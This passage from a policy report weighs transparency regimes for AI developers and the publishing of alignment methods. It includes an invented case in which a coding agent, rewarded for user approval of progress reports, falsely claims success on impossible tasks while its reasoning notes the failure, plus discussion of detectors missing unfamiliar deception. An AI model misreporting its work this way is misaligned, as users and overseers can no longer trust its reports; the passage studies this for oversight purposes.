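The planners compare this with three alternatives. Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside secured sites with American and Chinese auditors, and the public would get redacted reports. A stricter version would also stop the people inside from leaving or contacting anyone outside. The third would ban large-scale AI research.

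| Option | Algorithmic advances likely to leak | How well the public could debate safety evidence | New models allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | About 67% | Very well | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | About 47% | Depends on the redactions | Yes |
| Sealed sites | About 14% | Hardly at all | Yes |
| Ban | None to leak | No new models to debate | No |

The percentages are rough guesses by people who acknowledge that they aren't security experts. If the guesses are roughly right, redaction protects less than firms might hope. Filtering reduces the estimated leak by only 20 percentage points, because researchers would still remember the ideas.

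The planners prefer total transparency because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects using leaked research. They also expect transparency to weaken the race between developers, as immediate publication does in Gan's model. And evaluators wouldn't have to guess in advance which questions to ask.

But it would strip firms of nearly everything they now protect as trade secrets. The METR evaluator likes the idea but accepts that it would mean "essentially wiping out their ludicrously valuable IP" and giving away much of America's lead over China. The leading developers would almost certainly fight it in Congress and the courts, though some of the developers trailing them might quietly support it. It could also discourage firms from running experiments that might embarrass them, as the threat of lawsuits could.

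A national alignment programme couldn't adopt the plan by itself, since China could then read American research without publishing its own. Filtered transparency is closer to what firms have already accepted from METR. It has the same weakness, because most experts would have to rely on the few who had been inside the firms.

### Can alignment be public while capabilities stay private?

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an online essay, argues that governments should publish their alignment methods, including code and tests that anyone could run, but keep secret how they make models more powerful. The essay is mainly about states, which it expects to take over the AI race from companies. It argues that a country gives up almost nothing by helping an adversary keep control of its own AI, and becomes safer itself.

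*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a precedent for this kind of sharing. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

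Few training methods are so easy to separate from the product. The essay concedes that RLHF improves both alignment and capability. For mixed methods like this, it proposes removing the details that help capability, or accepting a small loss where that is impossible. Any such loss contradicts the essay's claim elsewhere that publication sacrifices nothing. The loss may also be much larger for a company than for a country, because a method that wouldn't help a country win a war could still attract customers.

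Some kinds of alignment work are easier to separate from trade secrets. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which rival states might cooperate, and judged shared protocols and verification the least risky. Protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, and can often be done without revealing how the model works. They judged shared infrastructure and evaluations riskier, partly because tests for weapons-related abilities can involve secret information. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* lists tests among the easiest things to publish, but it mainly considers whether they would make a model more capable.

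The separation therefore works reasonably well for warnings, protocols and some kinds of verification, but badly for the training methods that firms most want to protect. The essay proposes that an independent authority decide which methods count as alignment. Firms would lobby the authority fiercely, because its decision on a single method could be worth a lot of money.

Publication also helps people with bad intentions. *Position* (2026) warns that the alignment community is unintentionally building tools for censors. For example, a technique that stops a model from explaining how to make a bomb might also stop it from discussing a massacre that a government denies. The paper doesn't call for an end to alignment research. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that alignment papers routinely include a short assessment of whether their methods would help malicious users. This would take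 firms little effort, although some would use the assessment to justify secrets they wanted to keep anyway.

### One finding, four kinds of reader

An invented case shows how the tiers might work. A developer trains a coding agent partly by rewarding it when users like its progress reports. It then gives the agent 1,000 impossible tasks, and the agent claims success on 180. Another version, trained the same way but without that reward, claims success on 40. In most of the 180 cases, the agent's written reasoning mentions the failure that its report leaves out. The developer concludes that the reward encourages the agent to deceive people.

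| Reader | What they would see | What a redaction would remove | Could they check the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The type of reward, both rates, a few examples and a list of what is missing | The exact reward formula, the training data and most of the reasoning | Only how often a released model makes false reports |
| Accredited researchers | Both versions, the reasoning, the formula and the training records, on the firm's machines | Customer data and unrelated methods | Mostly |
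| The regulator | The same, plus which products were affected, when managers knew and what they did | Nothing relevant | Yes, if it has skilled staff |
| Rivals | The public version, with an early warning if the fault is urgent | The same as for the public | They could look for the fault in their own models |

The description of the reward is the most important thing to keep in the public version. Without it, readers would learn only that some unnamed reward had made a model less honest, and other developers wouldn't know what to look for. The firm might still want to cut the description, because it reveals that the firm trains its agent on users' opinions of progress reports, which may be one reason customers like the product. A programme should settle beforehand that the type of reward will be public and that the firm can keep the formula and the data secret.

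Removing the reasoning would prevent the public from telling whether the agent had lied or had honestly believed that it had finished. Accredited researchers could read a random sample of the 180 cases and publish how many looked deliberate, since a few examples chosen by the firm wouldn't settle the question.

The gap between the two versions is 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.7, so luck in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain it. But two training runs can turn out differently for reasons unrelated to the reward. To rule this out, the firm would have to train each version several times, which could be very expensive. A university could try the same kind of reward on a small public model. If that model also began to make false reports, the firm's explanation would be more believable, though still unproven for the larger model.

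Accredited researchers could confirm both rates, and fingerprints would show that they had tested the same files as the firm. The researchers would still need the training records to know that the two versions differed only in the reward. Methods for proving which data a model was trained on would help, and Bucknall and colleagues list them as a possible subject for international cooperation.

It would be harder to check that the firm had fixed the problem. Suppose it changed the reward and false claims fell to 50 in 1,000. The agent might have become more honest, or it might have learned to mislead people in ways that the tasks didn't reveal. Goyal and colleagues got poor results on unfamiliar lies, which suggests that a detector trained on false progress reports could easily miss such deception. The researchers should therefore report which kinds of deception they looked for and not certify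 the agent as honest.

The firm would probably be reluctant to publish even the short version, because it would be the only developer to have published a bad result. The regulator could make publishing easier by having every developer run the same 1,000 tasks and releasing all the results on the same day.
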